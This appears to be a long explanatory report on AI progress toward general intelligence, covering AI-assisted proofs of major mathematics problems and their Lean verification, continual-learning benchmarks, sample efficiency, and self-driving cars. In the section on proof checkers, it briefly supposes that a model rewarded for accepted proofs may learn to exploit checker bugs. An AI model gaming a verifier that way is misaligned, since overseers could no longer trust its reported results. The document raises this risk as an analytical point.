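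The research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 to test AI on mathematics well beyond Olympiad level. Its hundreds of original problems can each take a specialist hours or days, and a program can check the answers. Leading models solved under 2% of them. Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, looked at some of the problems and expected them to resist AI for several years. Todd also suspected that solving difficult problems with known answers was very different from having a new insight. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few who predicted what happened next, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

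Tao had a more specific reason to expect the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem, to be difficult. He said in a March 2026 interview that mathematicians were "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created" for it, or else a new connection found between two separate areas (quoted in Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

AI succeeded first at contest problems. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, using general reasoning models rather than specialist systems. Each model solved five of the six problems in ordinary language within the students' time limit. The best score on the FrontierMath benchmark rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

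Progress on research problems was slower. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a catalogue of about 1,000 questions that Paul Erdős left behind. About 380 of them had solutions by September 2025, according to a count by Tao reported in The Decoder. People and AI, separately and together, solved roughly 50 more in early 2026, but few specialists had ever tried hard to solve many of these questions. In February, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten problems from the work of leading experts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

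### Points one unit apart

In 1946, Erdős posed the unit distance problem, which is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among $n$ points in a plane.

A row of $n$ points spaced one unit apart has $n-1$ pairs at that distance. In a large square grid with the same spacing, every point away from the edges has four neighbours one unit away, which gives about $2n$ pairs because each pair is shared by two points. The count rises further if the grid is shrunk so that one unit is $\sqrt{65}$ grid steps. Because $65=1^2+8^2=4^2+7^2$, two points are then one unit apart, by Pythagoras's theorem, if one is one step across and eight up from the other, or four across and seven up. Counting every direction, each point away from the edges has 16 partners, for about $8n$ pairs. Larger numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more pairs, but they need larger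 grids, and the multiplier in front of $n$ grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of $n$.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any $\delta>0$, the number of pairs is below $n^{1+\delta}$ once $n$ is large enough. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this. For one fixed $\delta>0$, the model found arrangements with more than $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for arbitrarily large $n$.

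According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the result came from a straightforward query to a chatbot, and the proof was the first by AI that mathematics' top journal would probably have published if people had written it. The construction comes from algebraic number theory. One mathematician told The Decoder that such constructions had more to offer on questions of this kind "than we suspected", and expected number theorists to look at other problems in geometry. This is close to Tao's second idea, connecting areas that people had not properly joined.

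### Three problems in three months

Three more famous problems were solved that autumn. Accounts appear in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) and *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and in Williams.

| Announced in 2026 | Problem | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September, OpenAI | Navier–Stokes | Can the smooth motion of a fluid in three dimensions break down? | Yes |
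| 26 October, OpenAI | Local smoothing conjecture | Is there a particular limit on how sharply waves can focus over time? | Yes |
| 20 November, Levent Alpöge with Anthropic's Claude | Riemann hypothesis | Do the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line? | Yes |

Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million.

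The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral $\mathrm{li}(x)$, estimates $\pi(x)$, the number of primes up to $x$. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the formula overshoots by about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that, for every $x$ from 2,657 upwards,

$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)|<\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}.$$

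At a trillion this allows an error of about 1.1 million. Bernhard Riemann's original version, from 1859, concerned the zeta function, which for $s>1$ is

$$\zeta(s)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^s}=\prod_{p\ \text{prime}}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}.$$

The product on the right encodes the primes by having one factor for each. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, where it equals zero at infinitely many points. Riemann proposed that all of these zeros, except the well-understood ones at negative even numbers, lie on the line where the real part of $s$ is ½. Computers have checked the first ten trillion without finding an exception, but they cannot check infinitely many zeros this way.

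VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in about six weeks. Instead of an ordinary paper, he published a four-page note with 17 million lines of computer code, according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Within a week, Luke Sernau and collaborators had a version about 76,000 lines long.

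### How the proofs came about

Alpöge had a large part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started in an easier setting and steered the work towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. The proof therefore shows what an expert and a model can do together, but not that the model could have done it alone.

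The Navier–Stokes proof is better evidence of what AI can do with little human direction. According to OpenAI's timetable, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the company set AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others on 1 September, and they had the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours later. Quanta Magazine reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it at once. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, citing OpenAI's account, adds that the agents exchanged messages in groups and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They used 2.7 million messages on this problem. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

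The agents had one advantage, because OpenAI began after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and it helps to know that a solution is within reach. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions. He was told that the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training. If the model had learned from their drafts, the result would be weaker evidence of its originality. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result on the same equations.

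Most parts of this process existed in 2022. In February 2022, OpenAI described a language model that generated proof steps, which Lean checked. OpenAI trained the model further on the proofs that worked, and it solved some olympiad problems. DeepMind's AlphaCode was already generating huge numbers of candidate programs and filtering them with tests. Lean dates from 2013, and volunteers had spent years building Mathlib, its library of checked mathematics.

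Models later learned to produce long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, and large groups of agents began to pool their findings. Models also became fluent in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) says that writing such proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated in 2005 that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week. In September 2026 an Anthropic model finished formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, a project that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had been working on, as he describes in Xena's *FLT* (2026).

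None of these additions is clearly a new basic idea, so the middle toolbox seems to have been enough for research mathematics. That conclusion is partly guesswork because the companies disclose so little. Jim Portegies, a mathematician in Eindhoven, complained to Scientific American that companies often keep key details private, and AlphaProof's methods took more than a year to appear in a journal. OpenAI describes the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and that model may contain something outsiders don't know about.

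### What a proof checker can establish

Lean breaks a proof into steps and checks each against fixed rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that these steps go down to the foundations of mathematics and are far too many to check by hand. Computers can therefore check a proof that no person understands. But Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) shows that "checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems to.

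The formal statement has to match the theorem people care about. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but suppose that someone writes in Lean that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$,

$$n\ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n+b^n\ne c^n.$$

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude 0 is false, because $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody could prove it. A more dangerous mistake makes a statement too easy, so that a valid proof proves the wrong theorem. For difficult subjects, the definitions alone can fill thousands of lines. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked all the crucial ones.

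The code must then compile and prove that exact statement. Compiling the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Finally, the proof checker must be sound. Lean had a bug in 2026 that could have let it accept a false proof. Such bugs matter more with AI than with human authors, because a model rewarded for accepted proofs may learn to exploit them.

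The Riemann proof passed all four tests. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib, and that dozens of people compiled the code. Two programs confirmed that the proved theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been mathematically proved never to accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors.

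Other results have had less scrutiny. OpenAI released 722 papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. In around 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

### Why mathematics yielded

A checker helps both in training and in use. During training, it can mark millions of attempts without a human teacher, which is what reinforcement learning needs. During use, it makes a rare success valuable. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

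$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p=0.001$ and $N=10{,}000$, the chance that at least one attempt is right is over 99.99%. About ten of the 10,000 attempts would be right, and a checker can pick them out. Without a checker, somebody would have to find those ten among 9,990 wrong answers, many of them plausible. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but the advantage is still large.

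Mathematics also suits AI because a model can do it entirely in text, without waiting for an experiment or a customer, and because the published literature is huge and may already contain the pieces of an answer. In 2016, the quantum computing researcher Henry Yuen left open a problem about how quickly the chance of winning falls when players must win many copies of a quantum game at once. OpenAI's AI solved it about a month after Yuen tried GPT-5.5 on it without much progress. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the proof is correct. The proof starts where his paper left off and goes further with techniques that are "probably known", collectively, to specialists in neighbouring fields. Good mathematicians also combine techniques this way, though few people know that many fields.

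There is some evidence that AI can succeed without a program checking every step, which makes these results more informative about its prospects in other fields. According to OpenAI's timetable, the agents found the Navier–Stokes proof before the translation into Lean began, so they could apparently recognise a good argument without it. More than half of the October papers had no Lean code, and by mid-November there had been only three retractions, because of a sign error, though more may follow as specialists read the papers.

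Still, a model that judges informal proofs well may have learned to do so from practice that a program could grade. Physics is a harder test. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at Stanford and OpenAI, used GPT-6 Astra to write an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity, which VentureBeat reports physicists actively contest. No program can settle that dispute, so a model trained on such work would have to learn from slow and conflicting human opinions. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

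The proofs show that current tools can do original research, at least in mathematics. They are weaker evidence that these tools could do the work of a manager or a historian, where nobody can say exactly what a correct answer is.

### Solving and understanding

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains the full text. The medallists accept that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", but they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark.

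In their view, solving a famous problem was until now a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then study and simplify until students could learn it. A company that aims directly at solutions can get them without that insight, and often announces them too quickly to write them up properly or credit earlier work. The medallists also worry about students, who develop their skills on problems that AI could now solve for them.

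The Riemann proof, ten weeks later, fits their description well. For the first few days, people could be certain that the proof was correct but could not explain why the hypothesis is true. The shorter version suggests that much of the original was padding, and readable explanations have begun to appear, so this gap in understanding may be temporary.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind thinks the objections "will not age well" and replies that mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before. No individual can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, which fills thousands of pages written over several decades, and AI's proofs may likewise need a "village of mathematicians" to interpret them. But those mathematicians would need time and training. In October OpenAI called its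 manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues also fear lasting damage if people rush to put everything into Lean.

The medallists' distinction also matters for AGI. Mathematicians choose which questions to ask, invent definitions and decide which results deserve a theory, and a list of solved conjectures does not directly measure any of this work. People chose every problem in the table. Companies have mostly tested AI on problems that somebody else had already stated, so the table does not show that AI cannot do the other work.

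### The problems still open

Quanta Magazine counted six unsolved Millennium problems before the Navier–Stokes proof. That proof and the Riemann proof leave four: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the Yang–Mills problem. The Hodge conjecture concerns the shapes that equations define, and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture concerns the fractions that solve certain cubic equations. Part of the Yang–Mills problem is to prove that a theory of the kind physicists use for nuclear forces has a "mass gap", a smallest possible mass for its particles.

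Cubic equations of this type, called elliptic curves, have a rank, which measures how plentiful their solutions are. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and in 2024 he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29. No person or machine has proved whether ranks have an upper limit.

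## Learning on the job and from little data

A mathematician who spends a year on a proof usually becomes a better mathematician. A language model lacks this ability, called continual learning. Its weights don't change when it finds a proof, so it starts the next problem with no more skill than before. The writers who classified the remaining obstacles disagreed about this one more than any other, and several groups measured it in 2026.

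### Why use leaves the weights alone

When a customer uses a model, it makes predictions as it did in training, but no algorithm adjusts its weights afterwards. The model computes temporary values for every token in its context, which is all the text it can process at one time. These values let it use a fact it has just read for the first time. But they last only for the session, so whatever the model worked out is lost unless the harness has stored it.

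*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) contrasts language models with animals, which learn over seconds, hours and years. A language model learns only during training, which is slow and expensive. Using the model is fast but doesn't change it. People also consolidate new memories during sleep, with little harm to older ones.

Companies have practical reasons to keep the weights fixed. One model serves millions of customers, and an update based on one customer's documents could reveal them to another. Such an update could also undo the safety training. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it, and withdrew it within a day because users had taught it to post racist messages. A company may train its next model on some customers' conversations, but that model arrives months later and is the same for everyone.

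### Six weeks at a small firm

Suppose an AI assistant joins a twelve-person firm that restores old windows. It answers email, drafts quotes and books jobs, and it has four things to pick up:

- In the first week, the owner mentions once that a client, Mrs Adeyemi, prefers phone calls to email.
- Quotes for churches leave out scaffolding, because churches hire their own. Nobody says so, but five quotes over a month follow the pattern.
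- The owner approves every quote above £2,000 until week four, when the limit rises to £5,000.
- The staff know which complaints the owner must hear about immediately, though none of them could write down how they know.

A good new employee would probably have learned all four by the end of week six.

The simplest remedy is to keep everything in the context. If the firm's messages and the assistant's own work come to 40,000 tokens a day, thirty working days produce 1.2 million tokens, and a one-million-token context is full after day 25. Until then, the model has access to Mrs Adeyemi's preference, both approval limits in order, and all five church quotes. It may still miss the scaffolding pattern, which is a few lines in a long record. Longer records also need much more computation, because standard attention compares each token with every earlier one. A record of $n$ tokens takes about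 $n^2/2$ comparisons in each layer of the network, so doubling the record quadruples the work. Once the context is full, the harness has to delete or summarise the oldest part, and a summary written in week five could easily omit a remark made in week one about phone calls.

Written notes last longer. The assistant saves them in a memory store, and the harness retrieves the relevant ones for each new request. In a common method, a neural network turns every note and every request into a list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The harness then computes

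$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

for the request $q$ and each note $d$, and puts the notes with the highest values into the context. Any request that names Mrs Adeyemi should find the note about her, even years later. The approval limit is riskier, since the search may return the old note without the new one. The store contains the scaffolding rule only if the assistant noticed the pattern and wrote it down.

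Notes work least well for the fourth item, the judgement about complaints. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this point in 2025 by imagining a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next student. No student could play well just from reading the instructions, however good they became.

The third remedy is to train the model further on the firm's records. This has the best chance of teaching the judgement about complaints, because training can pick up patterns that nobody has put into words, such as a writer's style. It is a poor way to teach the model about Mrs Adeyemi, because training makes small adjustments over many examples and she came up only once. The firm would also need its own copy of the model, or at least its own small set of additional weights.

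### Catastrophic forgetting

Further training can also destroy what a model has already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to other numbers. When they trained it to add two, it quickly lost the ability to add one.

Even a network with only two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ can forget an old task while learning a new one. Suppose the first task is to answer 2 when the input is $(1,1)$, which the weights $(1,1)$ do. The second task is to answer 3 when the input is $(1,0)$. Training on the second task changes only $w_1$, because $x_2$ is zero, and it stops at $(3,1)$. The network now answers 4 to the first input. The weights $(3,-1)$ would get both right, but they fit the second task's data no better than $(3,1)$ does.

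If the trainer mixes in examples of the first task, the algorithm does find $(3,-1)$. AI companies can likewise include old material when they train a new version. This is expensive at full scale, and the window firm doesn't have the old material. Other methods penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or freeze the original weights and train a few extra ones.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight remedies on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, and then to answer questions about biology, with 500 examples of each. One remedy, which repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions without changing its weights, raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. So a system can forget even when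 its weights stay fixed, if new instructions displace old ones. Only self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. It trains the model on new material while pulling it towards the answers it would have given before.

Self-distillation did badly when facts changed. The researchers trained the model on the new versions of Wikipedia facts that changed between November 2025 and February 2026. With self-distillation, its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect. Reinforcement learning handled the changed facts best among the methods that update weights, but it failed at predicting share prices, where the reward is mostly noise. The window firm needs a system that keeps most of its habits and replaces one, and no single remedy did both well. The paper acknowledges that larger models with long reasoning might behave differently.

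### How well the systems of 2026 learned

A capable assistant may do well in its sixth week without having learned anything. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system through a series of related problems twice, once keeping its experience and once starting afresh every time. Their score is

$$\frac{r_{\text{kept}}-r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max}-r_{\text{fresh}}},$$

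where $r_{\text{kept}}$ and $r_{\text{fresh}}$ are the average rewards in the two runs and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible. A system that earns 0.40 afresh and 0.55 with experience, out of a possible 1, has made 25% of the improvement open to it.

In one of the six tasks, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic column names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It earns more by using fewer queries, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, somebody renames the tables and changes some formats.

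The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole record in context, made 25.4% of the possible improvement. With GPT-5.4, Asawa and colleagues compared five ways of keeping experience:

| How GPT-5.4 kept its experience | Share of possible improvement | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole record in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
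| Codex, OpenAI's harness for programming | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, which revises a playbook after each problem | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model keeps up to date | 7.8% | $14.30 |

The first two are effectively tied, with margins of error of six and nine points. None of the purpose-built memory systems clearly beat keeping everything, which is discouraging because that approach runs out of room. Asawa and colleagues also found that systems formed wrong beliefs early and kept them even after feedback that their answers were wrong. An assistant with this fault would still be asking the owner to approve £3,000 quotes in week six. The systems did learn in some cases, such as sales forecasting, where Sonnet improved by the third problem and stayed better.

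*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), published in October, is closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 jobs. Each job has five assignments, and the later ones draw on earlier ones, including what the agent has learned about the user's preferences and the profession's conventions. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 47.67% of the 600 assignments when it could revise each once after feedback, and finished 28 of the 120 jobs.

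The work is hard and the marking strict, so this result may not be due only to poor learning. An assignment has about 27 requirements on average, and the agent must meet all of them. If it met each independently 97% of the time, it would pass only 44% of assignments even with nothing to learn. Opus 5 also didn't do steadily worse as it had more to remember. It passed 86% of the first assignments, then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the later ones it reached, though the jobs that got that far may have been the easier ones. The paper notes that measuring how much retained knowledge contributed would take a matching run in which the agent loses its memory before each job.

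Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, usually with half an hour for each. A quarter of the way through, agents that kept their history led those that started afresh by 24.0 points out of 100. By the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still did better with their history. Experience made the agents faster but barely improved their final results, perhaps because a strong agent starting afresh could rediscover in half an hour what the other remembered. An agent could not discover Mrs Adeyemi's preference just by thinking for longer.

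All three tests kept the weights fixed. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, updated the weights of two small open models. After each office or research task, the model received one piece of feedback, as it might from a busy colleague. When idle, it tried the task again on a saved copy of the files, used the feedback to grade its new attempts, and trained on the results by reinforcement learning. Both models improved during use and on tasks they had not seen, and kept their general abilities.

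This is the most encouraging of the four results for people who think existing tools are enough, because the method combines familiar parts. But the user was another AI model with a marking scheme, so it gave better feedback than most colleagues would. The office series also had 2,000 tasks, or about 67 every working day if spread over six weeks.

The tests by Asawa and colleagues and *Continual Learning Exam* came out before or soon after GPT-6 Astra, and neither covers that model or any newer one. Their results still make it hard to defend the 2023 prediction that no obstacle would last more than six months once people worked on it, at least if serious work on this obstacle began by October 2025.

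### A child's words and a model's

The number of examples a system needs matters because people seem to need so few. Alex Warstadt and the other organisers of the BabyLM contest estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

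Part of that difference exists because models also learn things no child knows, such as tax law and dozens of programming languages. Experiments with small training sets give a better idea of how much text language itself requires. In 2021 Yian Zhang and colleagues found that models needed 10 to 100 million words to learn most of the grammar and word meaning they were tested on, but billions to learn common-sense knowledge. The BabyLM contest, which began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words or fewer. On the contest's own tests, the first winners outscored some models trained on trillions of words, partly because they went over the same text many times. Presenting simple material before difficult material, as parents do, mostly didn't help.

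A network can learn grammar from a childhood's worth of words, but nobody has trained one on that amount and got the general competence of a 13-year-old. People disagree about whether this shows a defect in the learning method, because a child is born with some abilities and learns from more than words.

Unlike a network, which starts with random weights, a child starts with a brain shaped by evolution. Pretraining can therefore be seen as a substitute for both evolution and childhood, which would make it unfair to compare it with childhood alone. But the human genome is far too small to hold anything like the amount of text Llama 3 was trained on. It has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds at most 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. It could hold good rules for learning, which critics say networks lack.

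Children also learn from what they see. Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about two megabytes a second through the optic nerves, or around $10^{14}$ bytes in total. That is more than all the text used to train Llama 3. To test how much a network could learn from a small part of this input, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained one on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, together with what people nearby said. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But vision can't fully explain how children learn language, because children born blind learn to speak fluently. Like sighted children, they can touch and act on things and ask questions. Researchers also dispute how far earlier experience explains why teenagers can learn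 to drive in a few dozen hours.

Perhaps the fairest way to compare a model's learning with an adult's is to start after pretraining, when the model also knows a great deal. By that comparison, GPT-6 Astra looks efficient, since it needed fewer actions than the median person on most levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games. But it learned those games in its context and didn't keep the skill in its weights. Current models can learn quickly or retain what they learn, but they are poor at doing both at once.

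### Who thinks this needs a new idea

Park (2026), in *Position: Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI*, sees that split as fundamental. People's explicit memory, for facts and events, depends on a brain region called the hippocampus. Explicit memory can form after one exposure, keeps similar events separate, and can restore a whole scene from one cue. Implicit memory, for habits and skills, builds up slowly through repetition and error. Park argues that training a language model resembles only the implicit kind and cannot produce long-term planning, reflection on one's own thinking or symbolic reasoning, so AGI would need an artificial explicit memory.

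The comparison fits the training of weights well but the context less well, because a model can use a fact in its context after reading it once. Park compares a model's written reasoning to operating an abacus, which gives right answers by rule without any understanding of numbers. But models have now produced original proofs in several fields, so whatever they lack doesn't prevent advanced symbolic reasoning. Some of the medical evidence also counts against Park's view. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus was damaged at birth or in childhood. They could not remember the events of their day, but they had learned to speak and read and had acquired a good deal of factual knowledge at ordinary schools. Park's claim about lasting memory is better supported, because the 2026 scores for it are low.

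Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, rejects the current approach more completely. In *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), he says he is somewhat disappointed with the past eight years because the industry relied on human data and neglected learning from experience. He wants agents that adapt from a few cases, and points to babies, who leave a toy once they have nothing more to learn from it. He wants learning never to stop because of what he calls the "big world hypothesis": the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's knowledge is an approximation that needs constant updating. In July 2026 he left the company Keen to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) describes the lab's goal as an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts.

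In Sutton's design, called OaK for "options and knowledge", an agent sets its own problems. It picks out features of its situation, learns a skill for bringing each one about, and learns what each skill leads to, so that it can plan in large steps, such as taking a job, instead of small ones, such as moving a hand. Sutton admits that nobody can build it yet. He thinks AGI may take another five, ten or even twenty years, according to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026).

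He is more confident about forgetting. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method he and his colleagues published in 2024. They found that networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually lose the ability to learn new ones, and that occasionally resetting a few of the least useful units preserves that ability. But that work was mainly about learning new tasks, which is a separate problem from remembering old ones.

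Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agrees that something is missing but expects AGI soon. 图灵人工智能's *让AI像爱因斯坦* (2026) reports his view in June that a longer context will not produce long-term intelligence, and that agents also need memory, consolidation and a way not to forget. In October he shortened his forecast for AGI from three to five years to two to three, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In April he had named computing power, an engineering obstacle, as the biggest bottleneck. At MIT on 3 December, he emphasised two other gaps. 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026) reports that he finds today's systems inconsistent, since they still get basic questions wrong, and unable to come up with an original conjecture like Riemann's. These statements don't show whether he expects AGI to come from a new idea or from more work on existing ones, because his short forecast is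 compatible with both.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects methods very close to today's to be enough. The self-training assistants of Tan and colleagues are an early example of what he might mean.

A longer version of the window firm's six weeks would be a good test of whether this gap needs a new idea, as Sutton and Park claim. Several firms could each hire some human beginners and take on two copies of the same assistant for six months. One copy would keep its experience, and the other would start every morning with only the firm's written documents. Each month, the beginners and both copies would do new work that depends on the firm's habits, including a few that had recently changed, and the copies would also take a test of their older skills. Sutton and Park would be wrong if the experienced copy did as well as the beginners after a similar number of examples and lost none of its old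 skills, and its makers had used only notes, retrieval and the usual kinds of training. If several companies spent heavily on those methods and their assistants still stopped improving after a few weeks, that would be strong evidence that Sutton and Park are right.

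## Driving and household robots

Computers could follow a proof before they could cross a cluttered room and pick up a toy, whereas children learn these skills in the opposite order. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but "difficult or impossible" to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

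As Rickard explains in *Moravec's Paradox*, Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. Natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to improve sensing and moving, so people see and walk without noticing how much computation it takes. Abstract reasoning developed on top of those skills only recently. Moravec did not think machines would always lack the older skills, and in 1998 he estimated that cheap computers would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s.

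Evolutionary age cannot fully explain why physical skill is hard for machines. Animals have recognised objects by sight for about as long as they have grasped them, yet neural networks matched people at labelling photographs by about 2015, once researchers had collected more than a million labelled examples. Nobody had a comparable record of how people move their hands. Perhaps machines learn fastest whatever people have recorded in bulk, and physical skill is hard mainly because the recordings are missing. Driving is a good test of this idea because a company can record as much driving as it can afford.

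### Missed dates

People promised self-driving cars long before anyone could build one. At the 1939 World's Fair in New York, General Motors showed visitors a model of the America of 1960, with motorways that controlled the cars automatically.

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane chose driving as an example of work that computers would struggle to do. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to weigh so many things at once that the two economists could hardly imagine anyone writing down the rules. A contest that year supported their view. DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a million dollars for a vehicle that could drive itself across 142 miles of desert, and the best entrant covered about seven. But five vehicles finished a similar course in 2005, and by 2010 Google's cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads, with a person ready to take over.

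Developers then set confident dates for self-driving cars. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said in 2015 that his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021. All three missed their dates. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, closed in 2022. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, the year after one dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

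One reason for these mistakes is that a good demonstration is very weak evidence of safe driving. According to Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, human drivers in the places where it operates have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. If crashes happen independently at a rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of driving $m$ miles without one is

$$e^{-rm}.$$

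An average human driver therefore has a 99.6% chance of covering 1,000 miles without an injury crash. A car ten times as dangerous has a 96% chance, so almost anyone who watched it drive that far would be impressed.

### Waymo on city streets

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 11 years after the project began. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*), about twice as many as in April 2025.

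Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human rate, or about 841 fewer crashes over that distance. The reduction was largest at intersections, where Levy and Murnane's left turn takes place. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes there, while human drivers would have had about 404. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared to an expected 169.

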